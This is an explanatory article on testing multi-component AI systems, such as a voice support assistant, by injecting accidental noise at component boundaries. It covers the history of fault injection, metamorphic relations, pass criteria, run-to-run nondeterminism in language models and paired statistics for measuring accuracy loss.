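# Testing a multi-component AI system by injecting noise into its inputs and intermediate outputs

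## What a multi-component AI system is and why testers inject noise into it

Noise injection tests how an AI system behaves when some of its data is wrong. A tester puts errors into the system's inputs, or into what its parts pass to one another, and compares the results with those of a normal run. The method is most useful for systems with several parts, because an early error can grow or fade as it moves from one part to the next, and the final answer alone rarely shows which happened.

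Many AI products have several parts. A voice assistant, for example, may look like one model to its user but consist of several models, a search index and a good deal of ordinary code. Such a product is usually called a compound AI system, a term that first appeared in a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, according to the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025). That survey defines these systems as having a large language model (LLM) at the core, while Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, require only multiple interacting components that together tackle an AI task. They add that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline". The broader definition is more useful for testing, because a camera system with no language model can break in much the same ways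 as a system built around an LLM.

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) sorts the components of a multi-component AI system into models, which predict or generate; algorithms, which dispatch requests, check quality and combine results by fixed rules; and tools, such as databases, search indices and code interpreters. Control logic connects these components and determines which one processes an input and what context it gets. People build systems this way partly to save money. In the paper's three case studies, multi-component systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single models while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. However, each added component can fail in its own way. For instance, a router can save money by picking one model for each request before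 any model has run, but accuracy falls when it picks badly.

A component is any part of the system with its own input and output, such as a model, a retriever, a tool or a piece of code. A boundary is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. An intermediate output is anything one component passes to another before the final result, such as a transcript or a ranked list of documents.

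Lee and colleagues put this into mathematics by treating the system as a graph. Each component computes

Y = f(X; Θ)

where X is its input, Y its output, f the operation it performs and Θ its settings, such as model weights and prompts. X consists of the outputs of all the components that currently feed into it, joined end to end. In this notation, injecting noise at a boundary means replacing Y with an altered version, Y′, just before the next component takes it in, and leaving every f and Θ alone. The place where the tester makes the swap is the injection point. One complication is that the connections in the graph can switch on or off depending on the user's query and on earlier intermediate outputs. An altered Y can therefore change which components run at all, as well as what they produce.

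### One question through a voice assistant

Suppose a company that sells household appliances runs a voice support assistant with four components: a speech recogniser, a query rewriter, a retriever and an answer writer. Its testers have 400 recorded customer questions, each with a correct answer that staff have agreed on. This example and all its numbers are invented.

A customer calls and says, "Hi, I've had one of your heaters for fifteen days and I've opened the box. Can I still send it back?" The speech recogniser turns the audio into a transcript. The query rewriter removes the greeting and produces a short query that suits a search engine. The retriever searches the company's help pages with this query and returns a ranked list of passages. According to the top passage, customers may return heaters within 30 days, but the company deducts a 10% fee once the box is open. The answer writer,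 a language model, composes the reply from the rewritten query and the passages.

Now suppose the recogniser outputs "fifty" where the customer said "fifteen".

| Component | Output in the normal run | Output after the mishearing |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | "…one of your heaters for fifteen days…" | "…one of your heaters for fifty days…" |
| Query rewriter | return opened heater after 15 days | return opened heater after 50 days |
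| Retriever | heater returns passage ranked first | heater returns passage ranked first |
| Answer writer | Yes, until day 30, less a 10% fee | No, the 30-day limit has passed |

The retriever returned the same results in both runs, so a tester who checked only those results would miss the harm done by the mishearing. The wrong number reached the answer writer through the rewritten query, and the answer writer applied the correct rule to that number.

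Noise here means accidental errors like this one, which need not start with speech. If the heater passage is missing from the index, the retriever may return the general returns page instead, with its 14-day limit, and the assistant tells the customer on day 15 that it is too late. If a length limit cuts off the heater passage after its first sentence, the assistant promises a full refund without mentioning the fee. In both cases the reply is fluent but wrong, and no component raises an error.

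Noise comes from chance and from ordinary weaknesses in the equipment, whereas an attacker chooses the error that will do the most damage. The dependability researcher Arlat makes the same distinction for computer systems in general, classing physical disturbances and software bugs as accidental, and attacks and intrusions as malicious.

### End-to-end, isolated and in-place tests

An end-to-end test of the assistant plays the 400 recordings and checks the 400 answers, then repeats this with street noise mixed into the recordings. Suppose correct answers fall from 340 to 300. That drop is the loss customers would feel, but the company would learn little from it about what to repair. It could have happened because the recogniser garbled the product names, or because the recogniser made only small slips, which the rewriter then turned into a different question.

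An isolated test instead examines one component alone, on prepared inputs. The testers might type 400 tidy queries, send them straight to the retriever and find that it returns the right passage for 380. Inside the assistant, though, the retriever receives queries that the rewriter has produced from the speech recogniser's transcript, which may contain errors. Adding typing errors to the prepared queries does little to reproduce these conditions, because speech recognisers mostly get words wrong by substituting other, correctly spelt words. A retriever that can match the misspelling "heatre" to "heater" may still fail when the recogniser produces "eater".

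Variani and Riley (2025), in *Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)*, give an example from Google's work on voice search. A user asks for "the Scream painting", meaning Edvard Munch's, and gets pages about painting screens because the recogniser got one letter wrong. To measure the effect of such errors, they had people transcribe a set of test queries by hand, then ran the human and machine transcripts through the same retrieval system. Search quality was significantly better with the human transcripts in every language they tested. They also found that a lower word error rate, the standard score for a recogniser on its own, did not reliably go with better search results across languages. This comparison is weaker evidence, since languages differ in much besides their transcripts, but it fits the heater example, where one wrong word in a long sentence reverses the answer and a dropped "hi" would change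 nothing.

Google responded by removing the boundary. Its newer system turns the audio directly into a vector (a list of numbers that represents meaning) and searches with that, which avoids transcription errors. With no transcript to alter, a tester would have to inject noise into the audio or the vector instead.

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) present *SETA*, a method for tracing failures to components. They argue that end-to-end tests detect a failure but cannot assign it to a component, while isolated tests miss faults that arise from interactions between components and do not show how errors spread. They therefore test each component *in situ*, meaning that it stays inside the running system and works on the inputs it really receives while the tester records what passes between components. For the assistant, testers could change "fifteen" to "fifty" in the transcript, let the other three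 components run as usual, and compare each intermediate output with the one from the normal run. The table above records such a test on one question.

In-place testing also has drawbacks. The tester needs access to the boundaries between components, which may be hard to get when a component belongs to an outside supplier. The test also covers only the components that run during it. Chowdhury and D'Souza applied their method to a vision system for railway vehicles, in which an object detector calls one of five smaller classifiers when it finds, for example, a speed sign whose limit needs reading. Only two of the five classifiers ran in their experiments, so the results don't cover the other three. A component that rarely runs still needs an isolated test. In-place results also apply only to the version of the system that was tested. If the company replaces its speech recogniser, the rewriter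 will receive different mistakes, and the old figures for the rewriter may no longer hold.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction in research on automated driving. Offline testing runs a neural network by itself on a dataset collected without it, while online testing runs the network inside its application, where it interacts with its surroundings in a closed loop. In a car, each steering decision changes what the camera records next. The support assistant has no such loop when it answers a single question, so testing it in place is simpler than testing a car online. Prepared inputs are probably least realistic when there is a loop, because the component's own mistakes affect what it receives.

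### Where the method comes from

Engineers were injecting errors into machines long before language models existed. This practice, called fault injection, began with hardware. By 1987 a common technique was to force a chip's pin to stay at 0 or 1, known as a stuck-at fault, and check whether a fault-tolerant computer detected the fault and recovered. In *A Technique for Evaluating the Application of the Pin-Level Stuck-At Fault Model*, a NASA study, Palumbo and Finelli (1987) examined whether faults at the pins realistically imitate faults inside the chip. They drew an imaginary boundary with 48 pins around the circuitry of an existing processor so that they could inject faults on either side. They then ran a small program with and without faults and compared the signals at the pins. Many of the pin faults appeared realistic, but others clearly did not, especially in how long the resulting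 errors lasted. They considered their data too preliminary for a firm conclusion.

Injecting noise into an AI system has the same limitation as forcing a pin on a chip to a chosen value in a hardware test, because the injected error may not resemble one that occurs in practice. If a tester changes a word in a transcript by hand, the result is informative only if real speech recognisers make mistakes like that one.

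A decade later, testers had many more tools. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, an April 1997 survey by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes probes on chip pins, bombardment with heavy ions, and software that overwrites memory or alters a program's instructions. Software injection was cheaper and could target applications and operating systems, which hardware methods could hardly reach. One tool, Doctor, could deliberately lose messages between neighbouring nodes of a distributed computer, which is similar to dropping a passage before it reaches the answer writer. Experiments with another tool, Xception, showed that for certain units of a processor, up to 73% of the injected faults led to wrong results that nothing detected, an early parallel to fluent wrong answers. The survey also notes that fault injection covers only the faults that someone thought to imitate and does not yield the average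 time between failures in real use, which is still true.

Netflix applied the idea to large internet services. Its Chaos Monkey program shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, which pushed engineers to write services that could survive the loss. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how this grew into a discipline with controlled experiments. In one hypothetical example, engineers cause failures for a small group of users in the service that records where a viewer stopped watching. They leave a second group alone and compare how many videos each group starts per second. If the numbers match, the system has tolerated the fault.

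Basiri and colleagues also describe a failure that testing each service in isolation would not find. A service returns a temporary error, a cache in front of it stores that error by mistake, and other clients keep receiving it from the cache. Their measure of success carries over less well to AI systems. Netflix cared mainly about availability, and a dead server or a failed request is easy to recognise. The assistant that turns down a valid return is available throughout, so a tester has to check the content of its answers.

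Researchers in language processing have also studied errors that arose naturally in their systems, rather than injecting them. *When it's all piling up* (2015) examined a pipeline that builds timelines of events from many documents, and traced mistakes in the timelines back to the components they came from. Building a timeline depends on several earlier steps, including detecting the events and working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Natural errors are realistic, but the investigator can't control where or when they occur.

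Injection gives that control back, and testers now apply it to systems built on language models by altering the models' responses, the results of tools and the messages that pass between agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these messages with those in older distributed systems. Conventional networks use checksums, timers and retransmission to catch damaged or missing messages. Language-model agents often exchange free text, which each agent interprets for itself, and a message that has lost part of its evidence can still be perfectly readable.

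## Specifying the test: what must stay true, where to inject, and what counts as passing

"The assistant is reliable under noise" is too vague to test. It leaves open which questions, what noise and how many wrong answers the company would put up with. A testable version for the voice assistant might read:

> Testers mix street noise into customers' recorded phone questions about household appliances just before the recordings reach the speech recogniser, keeping the speech ten times as powerful as the noise. The assistant passes if, with 95% confidence, the share of questions it answers correctly drops by at most 5 percentage points from the clean run.

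A clean run uses the same test instrumentation without injecting errors. The sentence specifies the input population (phone questions about appliances), the injection point (the recogniser's input), the kind and severity of the noise, the outcome (a correct answer), the tolerated loss and the confidence. In the invented example, correct answers fall from 340 to 300 out of 400, a loss of 10 percentage points, so the assistant fails. The confidence matters when the result is closer to the tolerated loss, since a measured loss of 4 points could come from a true loss of 6.

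The choice of population can greatly change the result. *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues, 2025) generated tests from written descriptions of how a system should behave in particular scenarios, choosing scenarios that differed in meaning and covered the source documents broadly. Systems failed these tests twice as often as datasets people had assembled.

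Severity is harder to justify because any number looks arbitrary. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human ability as the standard for camera images. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in pictures altered with frost, blur and six other effects. The researchers measured each visible change on a scale from 0 (invisible, or an improvement) to 1, and estimated how much people could tolerate. For frost the limit was 0.84, so a vision model meets the requirement if its accuracy on frosted images up to that level is no lower than on the originals. The appliance company could similarly have staff transcribe calls at rising noise levels, then test its system at the highest level where staff still get the product and the numbers right.

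Language models may also answer the same question differently each time, so the pass criterion has to include how many runs must succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines the reliability of a tool-using agent, R(k, ε, λ), as the average probability that all k runs of a task succeed when testers reword the task with intensity ε and make the agent's tools fail with intensity λ. In a small experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash, single-run success fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, where the rewording included irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Because success varies with ε, reporting a success rate without it would be misleading.

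### Drawing the system and choosing the injection point

To find the possible injection points, the tester draws the system's graph, with a node for each component and an arrow for each route that data can take. Because some arrows are active only for certain inputs, *Optimas* (2025) separates the set of all possible arrows, E, from the subset E(x) that is active for input x. The tester should draw all of E and label each conditional arrow with what activates it.

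*Optimas* does not allow loops, but many real systems retry a step that went badly. Lee and colleagues use a graph that allows loops, in which an arrow can lead back to an earlier component when the system's current state meets a condition. They also make the two ends of the system explicit by adding a node where the user's query enters and a node that passes on the final answer unchanged.

The voice assistant's graph is a chain of its four components, with an extra arrow from the rewriter to the answer writer. Suppose the company adds a branch that sends delivery questions to an order database, and a loop that returns a query to the rewriter when the search finds nothing useful. The candidate injection points are then the audio, the transcript, the rewritten query, the passages, the database's reply and the request for a new query.

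Forks, loops and branches each need a decision:

- The rewritten query goes to both the retriever and the answer writer. Altering it before the fork imitates a mistake by the rewriter, while altering only the retriever's copy imitates a fault in the search request.
- In the loop, noise can strike once or on every pass. If it strikes once, a clean second attempt may rescue the answer.
- If only 12 of the 400 questions concern deliveries, noise in the database's reply can affect at most 12 answers, and the average will barely move however badly the assistant copes.

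*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) shows how much can depend on the injection point. It presents a system that assesses crop damage in photographs Kenyan maize farmers take for their insurance. A screening model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If this is at least 0.5, a diagnosis model labels the damage as drought or weeds; otherwise the system reports a healthy crop. The researchers added random noise, like that of a poor camera sensor, to the input of either model or both, and tested the system on 3,571 photographs. The drought score below is an F1 score, which combines the share of drought cases found with the share of drought labels that are right (1 is perfect).

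| Where the noise entered | Drought score | Healthy crops recognised | Photographs sent for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.893 | 44.9% | 86.4% |
| Screening model only | 0.893 | 21.2% | 92.6% |
| Diagnosis model only | 0.568 | 44.9% | 86.4% |
| Both models | 0.569 | 22.0% | 92.3% |

Noise put only into the screening model could not reach the diagnosis model, because each model receives its own copy of the original photograph and the screening model passes on only a decision about whether to diagnose. That decision could not change the diagnosis score either, because Hagbe and colleagues scored the diagnosis model on all 2,616 photographs of damaged crops, whether or not the screening model had sent them on. A tester who put noise only into the screening model would therefore conclude that diagnosis was perfectly stable, but the researchers credit that stability to the system's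 design rather than to the model.

Which row matters depends on where noise arises in practice. They assume that the diagnosis model gets clean images from a controlled server. That may hold when damage affects only the screening model's copy, but a cheap phone camera adds noise to the photograph before anyone copies it. The last row therefore seems the most realistic for camera noise, unless the server can clean the image.

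Even with noise in the screening model alone, the system recognised fewer than half as many healthy crops as it did without noise, so it was less stable than its drought score suggests. The diagnosis model has no "healthy" label, so it falsely reports damage for every healthy crop that reaches it. This happened to 526 of the 955 healthy crops even without noise.

### Judging the outputs

The most direct way to judge an output is to compare it with a known correct answer. The company has an agreed answer to each of its 400 questions, but it probably has no agreed rewritten query for each one, and many different queries would work. Testers can still check such intermediate outputs with a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998. *From Untestable to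 Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates it with squaring. Someone who doesn't know the square of a number still knows that changing the number's sign must leave the square the same.

Formally, let f be a component that turns inputs from a set X into outputs in a set Y. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define a metamorphic relation as a set

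R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2

which must contain the inputs x₁, …, xₙ together with their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) if f is correct. For practical testing, the version in Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, is easier to use:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. There are usually two inputs (n = 2). The tester changes a source input x₁ to make a follow-up input x₂, runs the component on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy Rₒ.

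The relations below for the classifier, detector and transcript follow Chowdhury and D'Souza, who tested both the railway system and a program that reads text in images. The last row is for the voice assistant.

| Output | Change to the input | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | Add fog to a picture of a speed sign | The label stays the same |
| Detected objects | Add fog to a picture of a railway line | Every object found was also found in the clear picture, with the same label and a box that overlaps the old one by more than 0.9 (shared area divided by combined area) |
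| Transcript | Blur an image that contains text | The two transcripts differ by at most 2 single-character edits |
| Answer | Remove the caller's greeting | The decision, the deadline and the fee stay the same, though the wording may change |

Each of these relations can go wrong. If a transcript contains digits, changing "15" to "50" takes two edits, so the disastrous mishearing in the heater example would pass. Dropping "Hi, " takes four and would fail, though it does no harm. A better relation for the assistant would compare the numbers, the product names and words such as "not". The detector's relation is satisfied even if the detector finds nothing in the fog, because no new or altered object appears. Chowdhury and D'Souza also compare which components ran, which would expose a missing speed sign because the speed-sign classifier would not start. An object that triggers no classifier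 could still go missing unnoticed.

False alarms arise when the output ought to change and the relation requires it to stay the same. Suppose testers change "fifteen days" to "fifty days" in the transcript and require the same rewritten query as before. The rewriter will fail for correctly passing on what it received. For the rewriter, the right relation is that the number in the query changes with the number in the transcript. For the whole assistant, the testers should still compare the reply with the answer to what the customer really said. (Some noise leaves a question impossible to answer, which is a matter for the choice of noise model.)

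Cho and colleagues measured how often both kinds of error occur by running about 560,000 tests with 36 relations on three older language models, including GPT-4. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests, but only 62% of the more than 900 violations the researchers checked by hand were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little, as when a misspelling meant to be harmless turned "capital" into "apitpul". In about 27% of all tests, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong. Newer models would presumably give different rates, but a model that makes the same mistake twice will always satisfy a relation that only requires the two answers to match.

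Relations that require the output to change offer some protection against a system that gives the same answer to every input. For example, an assistant that approves every return passes any test in which the answer should stay the same, but it fails when testers replace a recording about day 15 with one about day 50 and expect a refusal instead of an approval.

Some failures are visible only in the steps the system takes to reach its answer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for an agent that reaches the right end state while breaking mandatory rules on the way. Suppose noise in the query makes the retriever return nothing, and the answer writer gives the correct 30-day limit from its training data. That reply will be wrong once the company changes its policy. A useful check on those steps would require any deadline in the reply to appear in a retrieved passage.

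Gupta takes the opposite approach and counts two runs as equivalent if they reach the same end state, whatever the agent did in between. This works well for booking a meeting, where the order of the steps hardly matters. One of Chowdhury and D'Souza's relations is stricter and requires the same downstream components to run before and after a harmless change. That rule could penalise the assistant for good behaviour, such as calling a component that asks the customer to repeat an unclear question. The test should probably check only the steps the company considers mandatory, and record other path changes without counting them as failures.

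### Setting the pass marks

Testers should fix the pass marks before the first noisy run. After seeing a loss of 7 points, they can easily find reasons to accept it or decide that certain questions were unfair. A test with five injection points, four noise levels and three outcomes also produces 60 results, a few of which may look good by chance. The EU's AI Act likewise requires high-risk AI systems to be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

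The pass marks should come from the consequences of failure. Hagbe and colleagues required their system to recognise at least 95% of damaged crops, because a farmer whose damage goes unseen gets no payout, while a false alarm only leads to a review. With noise in the screening model, the system still recognised 97.6% of damaged crops. But a tester who checked only the 95% mark would have missed that its recognition of healthy crops had dropped to 21.2%, well below the 40% minimum the researchers had used to select the model.

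An average can hide a similar problem in the voice assistant. Suppose an improved version loses 8 correct answers out of 400 under street noise, a loss of 2 points. If 6 of the 8 come from the 20 questions about return deadlines, that group has lost 30 points, while the other 380 questions have lost about half a point. The company needs a separate limit on worst-group loss, the largest loss in any group of questions. It should also choose the groups in advance, because anyone who searches long enough will find a group that did badly by chance.

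Neither mark distinguishes a wrong answer from a request to repeat the question. The average loss is 2 points whether the assistant annoys 8 customers by asking them to repeat the question or confidently gives 8 wrong answers, which may lead some customers to throw away a heater they could have returned. Those wrong answers are silent failures, meaning wrong final results with no error, rejection or warning along the way. The company might require the assistant to keep the average loss within 5 points, the worst-group loss within 10 and the rise in silent failures within 1. With only 20 questions about deadlines, though, 10 points is 2 answers, so the company would need more recordings of that kind to measure the worst-group loss reliably.

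## Measuring ordinary variation and deciding how many runs are needed

Suppose the appliance company plays its 400 recordings to the assistant twice and changes nothing in between. Some answers will probably still switch between right and wrong. Until the testers know how many switch, they can't tell how much of the difference between a clean run and a noisy one comes from the injected noise.

### Why identical runs differ

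A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the token with the highest score, the same input often gives different answers. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

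The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its long sums, so the same request can produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. If the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different token. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how rounding differences also build up inside the model, from layer to layer and from one token to the next.

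In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32 to measure how often batching changed its output. The top-scoring token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two best scores were nearly tied. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. But rare changes add up over a long answer. Before the model was retrained to reduce the problem, 53.8% of its answers to school maths problems differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes.

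They also found that the effect disappears at some text lengths and batch sizes. Batching made no difference with texts of 512 tokens. With texts of 384 tokens, it made no difference in batches of 32 but did in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who tried only 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

Results also vary with hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition maths had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the deviation was zero, but the greater precision needs more memory and time. Fixing the order of the sums, the other remedy, also needs more of both. Thinking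 Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies this way, but in a separate speed test the method increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't make either change.

Small differences between runs can grow more in systems that take many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software problems. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Temperature zero did not make the results steadier, and in one configuration it cut the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Testers should keep the temperature that the product uses, because at temperature zero they may be measuring a noticeably worse system that still varies.

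The model is only one source of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) also lists retrieved documents, stored memory, live databases, the clock and changes in model version. For agents that use websites, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) adds timeouts and slow pages. Grading can vary too. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system at temperature zero in which the highest and lowest scores differed by 13 questions out of 1,540. It attributes part of the difference to an automatic judge that graded borderline answers inconsistently.

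Many task outcomes can change between runs even when the total barely does. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent completed 88 of 100 tasks in one run and 91 in another with the same prompts at temperature zero. Between the two runs, 6 tasks went from success to failure and 9 from failure to success, so 15 outcomes changed.

### The noise floor of each component

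The noise floor is how much an output varies between repeated clean runs on the same input. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, a framework for measuring how changes move through systems of this kind, define it for component i as

D_noise(i) = average of dᵢ(oᵢ, oᵢ′)

over pairs of runs in which the whole system received the same input. Here oᵢ and oᵢ′ are the component's outputs in the two runs, and dᵢ is the distance between them, which is 0 when they are identical. The distance depends on the type of output. For a category it is 1 if the category changed. For two sets of passages, it is 1 minus the number of shared passages divided by the number of different passages in the two sets together, so two sets of 20 with 15 in common are 1 − 15/25 = 0.4 apart. For free text, a separate model turns each text into a vector, and the distance grows with the angle between the vectors.

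A component with a high noise floor may be passing on variation from its inputs rather than creating it. Nilayam and Nayak call a component a noise origin if its output can change while all its inputs stay identical, and a propagator if its output changes only when an input does. They tested a question-answering system that searches twice before it answers, running it three times on each of 500 questions at temperature zero with a fixed random seed.

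| Component | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| First query writer | 0.233 |
| First retrieval | 0.267 |
| Second query writer | 0.312 |
| Second retrieval | 0.345 |
| Answer writer | 0.116 |

The retrieval steps have high noise floors, but whenever a query stayed the same, the retrieved passages did too. An engineer who tried to stabilise the retriever would achieve nothing, since all its variation came from the queries. (The figures for retrieval and for text also use different distances, so 0.267 and 0.233 aren't strictly comparable.)

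The voice assistant's testers could do the same by playing every recording twice. Suppose the two transcripts match for all 400 questions, but the rewritten queries differ for 40, and the passages differ for 24 of those 40. The rewriter is then a noise origin, while the retriever looks like a propagator. If the answers differ in wording for 60 questions, including 25 where the query and the passages were the same, the answer writer is also a noise origin. When a component's inputs never match between runs, testers can instead feed it one recorded input several times.

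These figures are the baseline for the noisy runs. If injected noise changes the rewritten query for 44 questions and a clean rerun changes it for 40, the noise has had little visible effect on the rewriter.

### Clean controls

A clean run should differ from a noisy run only in the injected error. To mix street noise into a recording, for example, the testers' software has to unpack the audio file, add the noise and compress the file again. Compression can blur speech a little. If the clean recordings skip this step, the testers will blame street noise for damage caused by compression. Clean runs should therefore go through the same steps with a do-nothing operation in place of the noise, such as adding silence. In Zhou and colleagues' study of messages between agents, both clean and faulty runs passed through the interception code, which forwarded every message unchanged in clean runs.

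Some of the changes Nilayam and Nayak injected set a field to the value it already had, which gave them a further check of this kind. These runs should differ from clean ones by no more than the noise floor, and a larger difference would suggest a fault in the test itself.

Testers also need to confirm that each injected fault reached its target. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 of the 16,200 fault-injection runs ended before the fault could do so. The researchers excluded these runs when estimating the effects, because including them would have attributed outcomes to faults that did not cause them.

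Testers need at least two clean runs to measure ordinary variation, and they should alternate these with the noisy runs. If all the clean runs happen on Sunday and all the noisy ones on Monday morning, a busier server or an overnight model update could look like an effect of the noise.

Testers can remove some of the variation by freezing parts of the system. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the retrieved documents, memory, tool list and policies that went into each model call, and using snapshots or recorded results for tools. If noise makes the rewriter produce a new query, however, there is no recorded search result for it. A frozen copy of the whole search index avoids this problem because the retriever can run any query against it. Freezing also makes the system look steadier than it will be for customers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a similar warning about tools that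 always return the same result. Frozen tests are best for isolating the effect of the noise, and a few live runs can then show how much variation live conditions add.

Caching can hide variation. A cache stores the reply to a request and returns it when the same request arrives again, so two clean runs may agree perfectly because the second never reached the model. The testers would then put the noise floor at zero and treat every changed answer in the noisy run as damage. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) took most results from a cache in their experiment on showing later stages the original problem again. They therefore re-ran one model's tests with no cache available, and at most 4 of 120 items differed in any test. Testers can make the same check by switching the cache off or by counting the calls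 that reach the model.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose the company now tries a milder street noise. The assistant answers 344 of the 400 questions correctly in the clean run and 320 under noise. Because both runs use the same questions, the testers can sort them into four groups:

| | Correct under noise | Wrong under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the clean run | 308 | 36 |
| Wrong in the clean run | 12 | 44 |

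The assistant lost 36 correct answers and gained 12. Four measures summarise this result in different ways:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (lost − gained) ÷ all questions | 24 ÷ 400 = 6 points |
| Retention | correct under noise ÷ correct in the clean run | 320 ÷ 344 = 0.93 |
| Clean-conditional loss | lost ÷ correct in the clean run | 36 ÷ 344 = 10.5% |
| Flip rate | (lost + gained) ÷ all questions | 48 ÷ 400 = 12% |

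The accuracy drop is closest to what customers would notice overall. Retention helps compare systems that start with different accuracy. Zhou and colleagues use clean-conditional loss to separate the damage done by a fault from failures that were already there. The flip rate includes every changed outcome, even those that cancel out in the total.

Suppose the testers repeat the clean run, and the assistant loses 10 correct answers and gains 10 others. The accuracy drop is 0 and retention is exactly 1, but the flip rate is 5% and clean-conditional loss, the share of previously correct answers lost, is 10 ÷ 344, or 2.9%. That loss is above zero because the measure ignores gains and because some of the 344 correct answers were lucky the first time. So roughly 2.9 of the 10.5 percentage points of clean-conditional loss under street noise would have appeared without the noise. The accuracy drop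 doesn't have this bias, since chance gains and losses tend to cancel out. The 12 gains under noise are probably chance as well, so they aren't evidence that street noise helps.

Retention can rise above 1 if the system happens to gain more correct answers under noise than it loses, or if someone divides by the score of a different configuration. It should compare the same configuration with and without noise. In one test by Bu and colleagues, a modified system solved 44 of 120 problems with a fault and 46 without one, a retention of 0.96. The original system had solved only 24 without a fault, and dividing 44 by 24 gives 1.83. That ratio shows that the modified system with a fault beats the original without one, but it mixes the harm from the fault with the benefit of the modification.

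### Whether the drop could be chance

The 400 questions are a sample of everything customers might ask, so the true drop could be larger or smaller than 6 points. To work out the uncertainty, give each lost answer a score of 1, each gained answer −1 and every other question 0. The average score is the drop, 0.06. The average of the squared scores is the flip rate, 0.12, because both 1 and −1 square to 1. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the squared average, and so the standard error of the drop is

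√[(0.12 − 0.06²) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives about 2.7 to 9.3 points.

The company had decided to accept a drop of at most 5 points, with 95% confidence. The assistant doesn't pass, because the interval reaches well above 5. But the testers haven't shown that the true drop exceeds 5 either, so it may make sense to collect more recordings before redesigning the system.

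Matching the questions makes the interval narrower. If the testers treated the two runs as separate groups of 400 customers, the interval would be 0.8 to 11.2 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unmatched formula typically required about twice as many questions as the matched one.

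McNemar's test addresses a simpler matter, whether there is any drop at all. It uses only the 48 questions whose outcome changed. If the noise had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

(36 − 12)² ÷ (36 + 12) = 576 ÷ 48 = 12

which chance alone would reach or exceed about once in 2,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0005). Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives p ≈ 0.0007. For the clean rerun, with 10 losses and 10 gains, the statistic is 0. The test already allows for ordinary variation of this sort, because random flips go both ways, but it can't correct for a service that got worse between the clean run and the noisy one.

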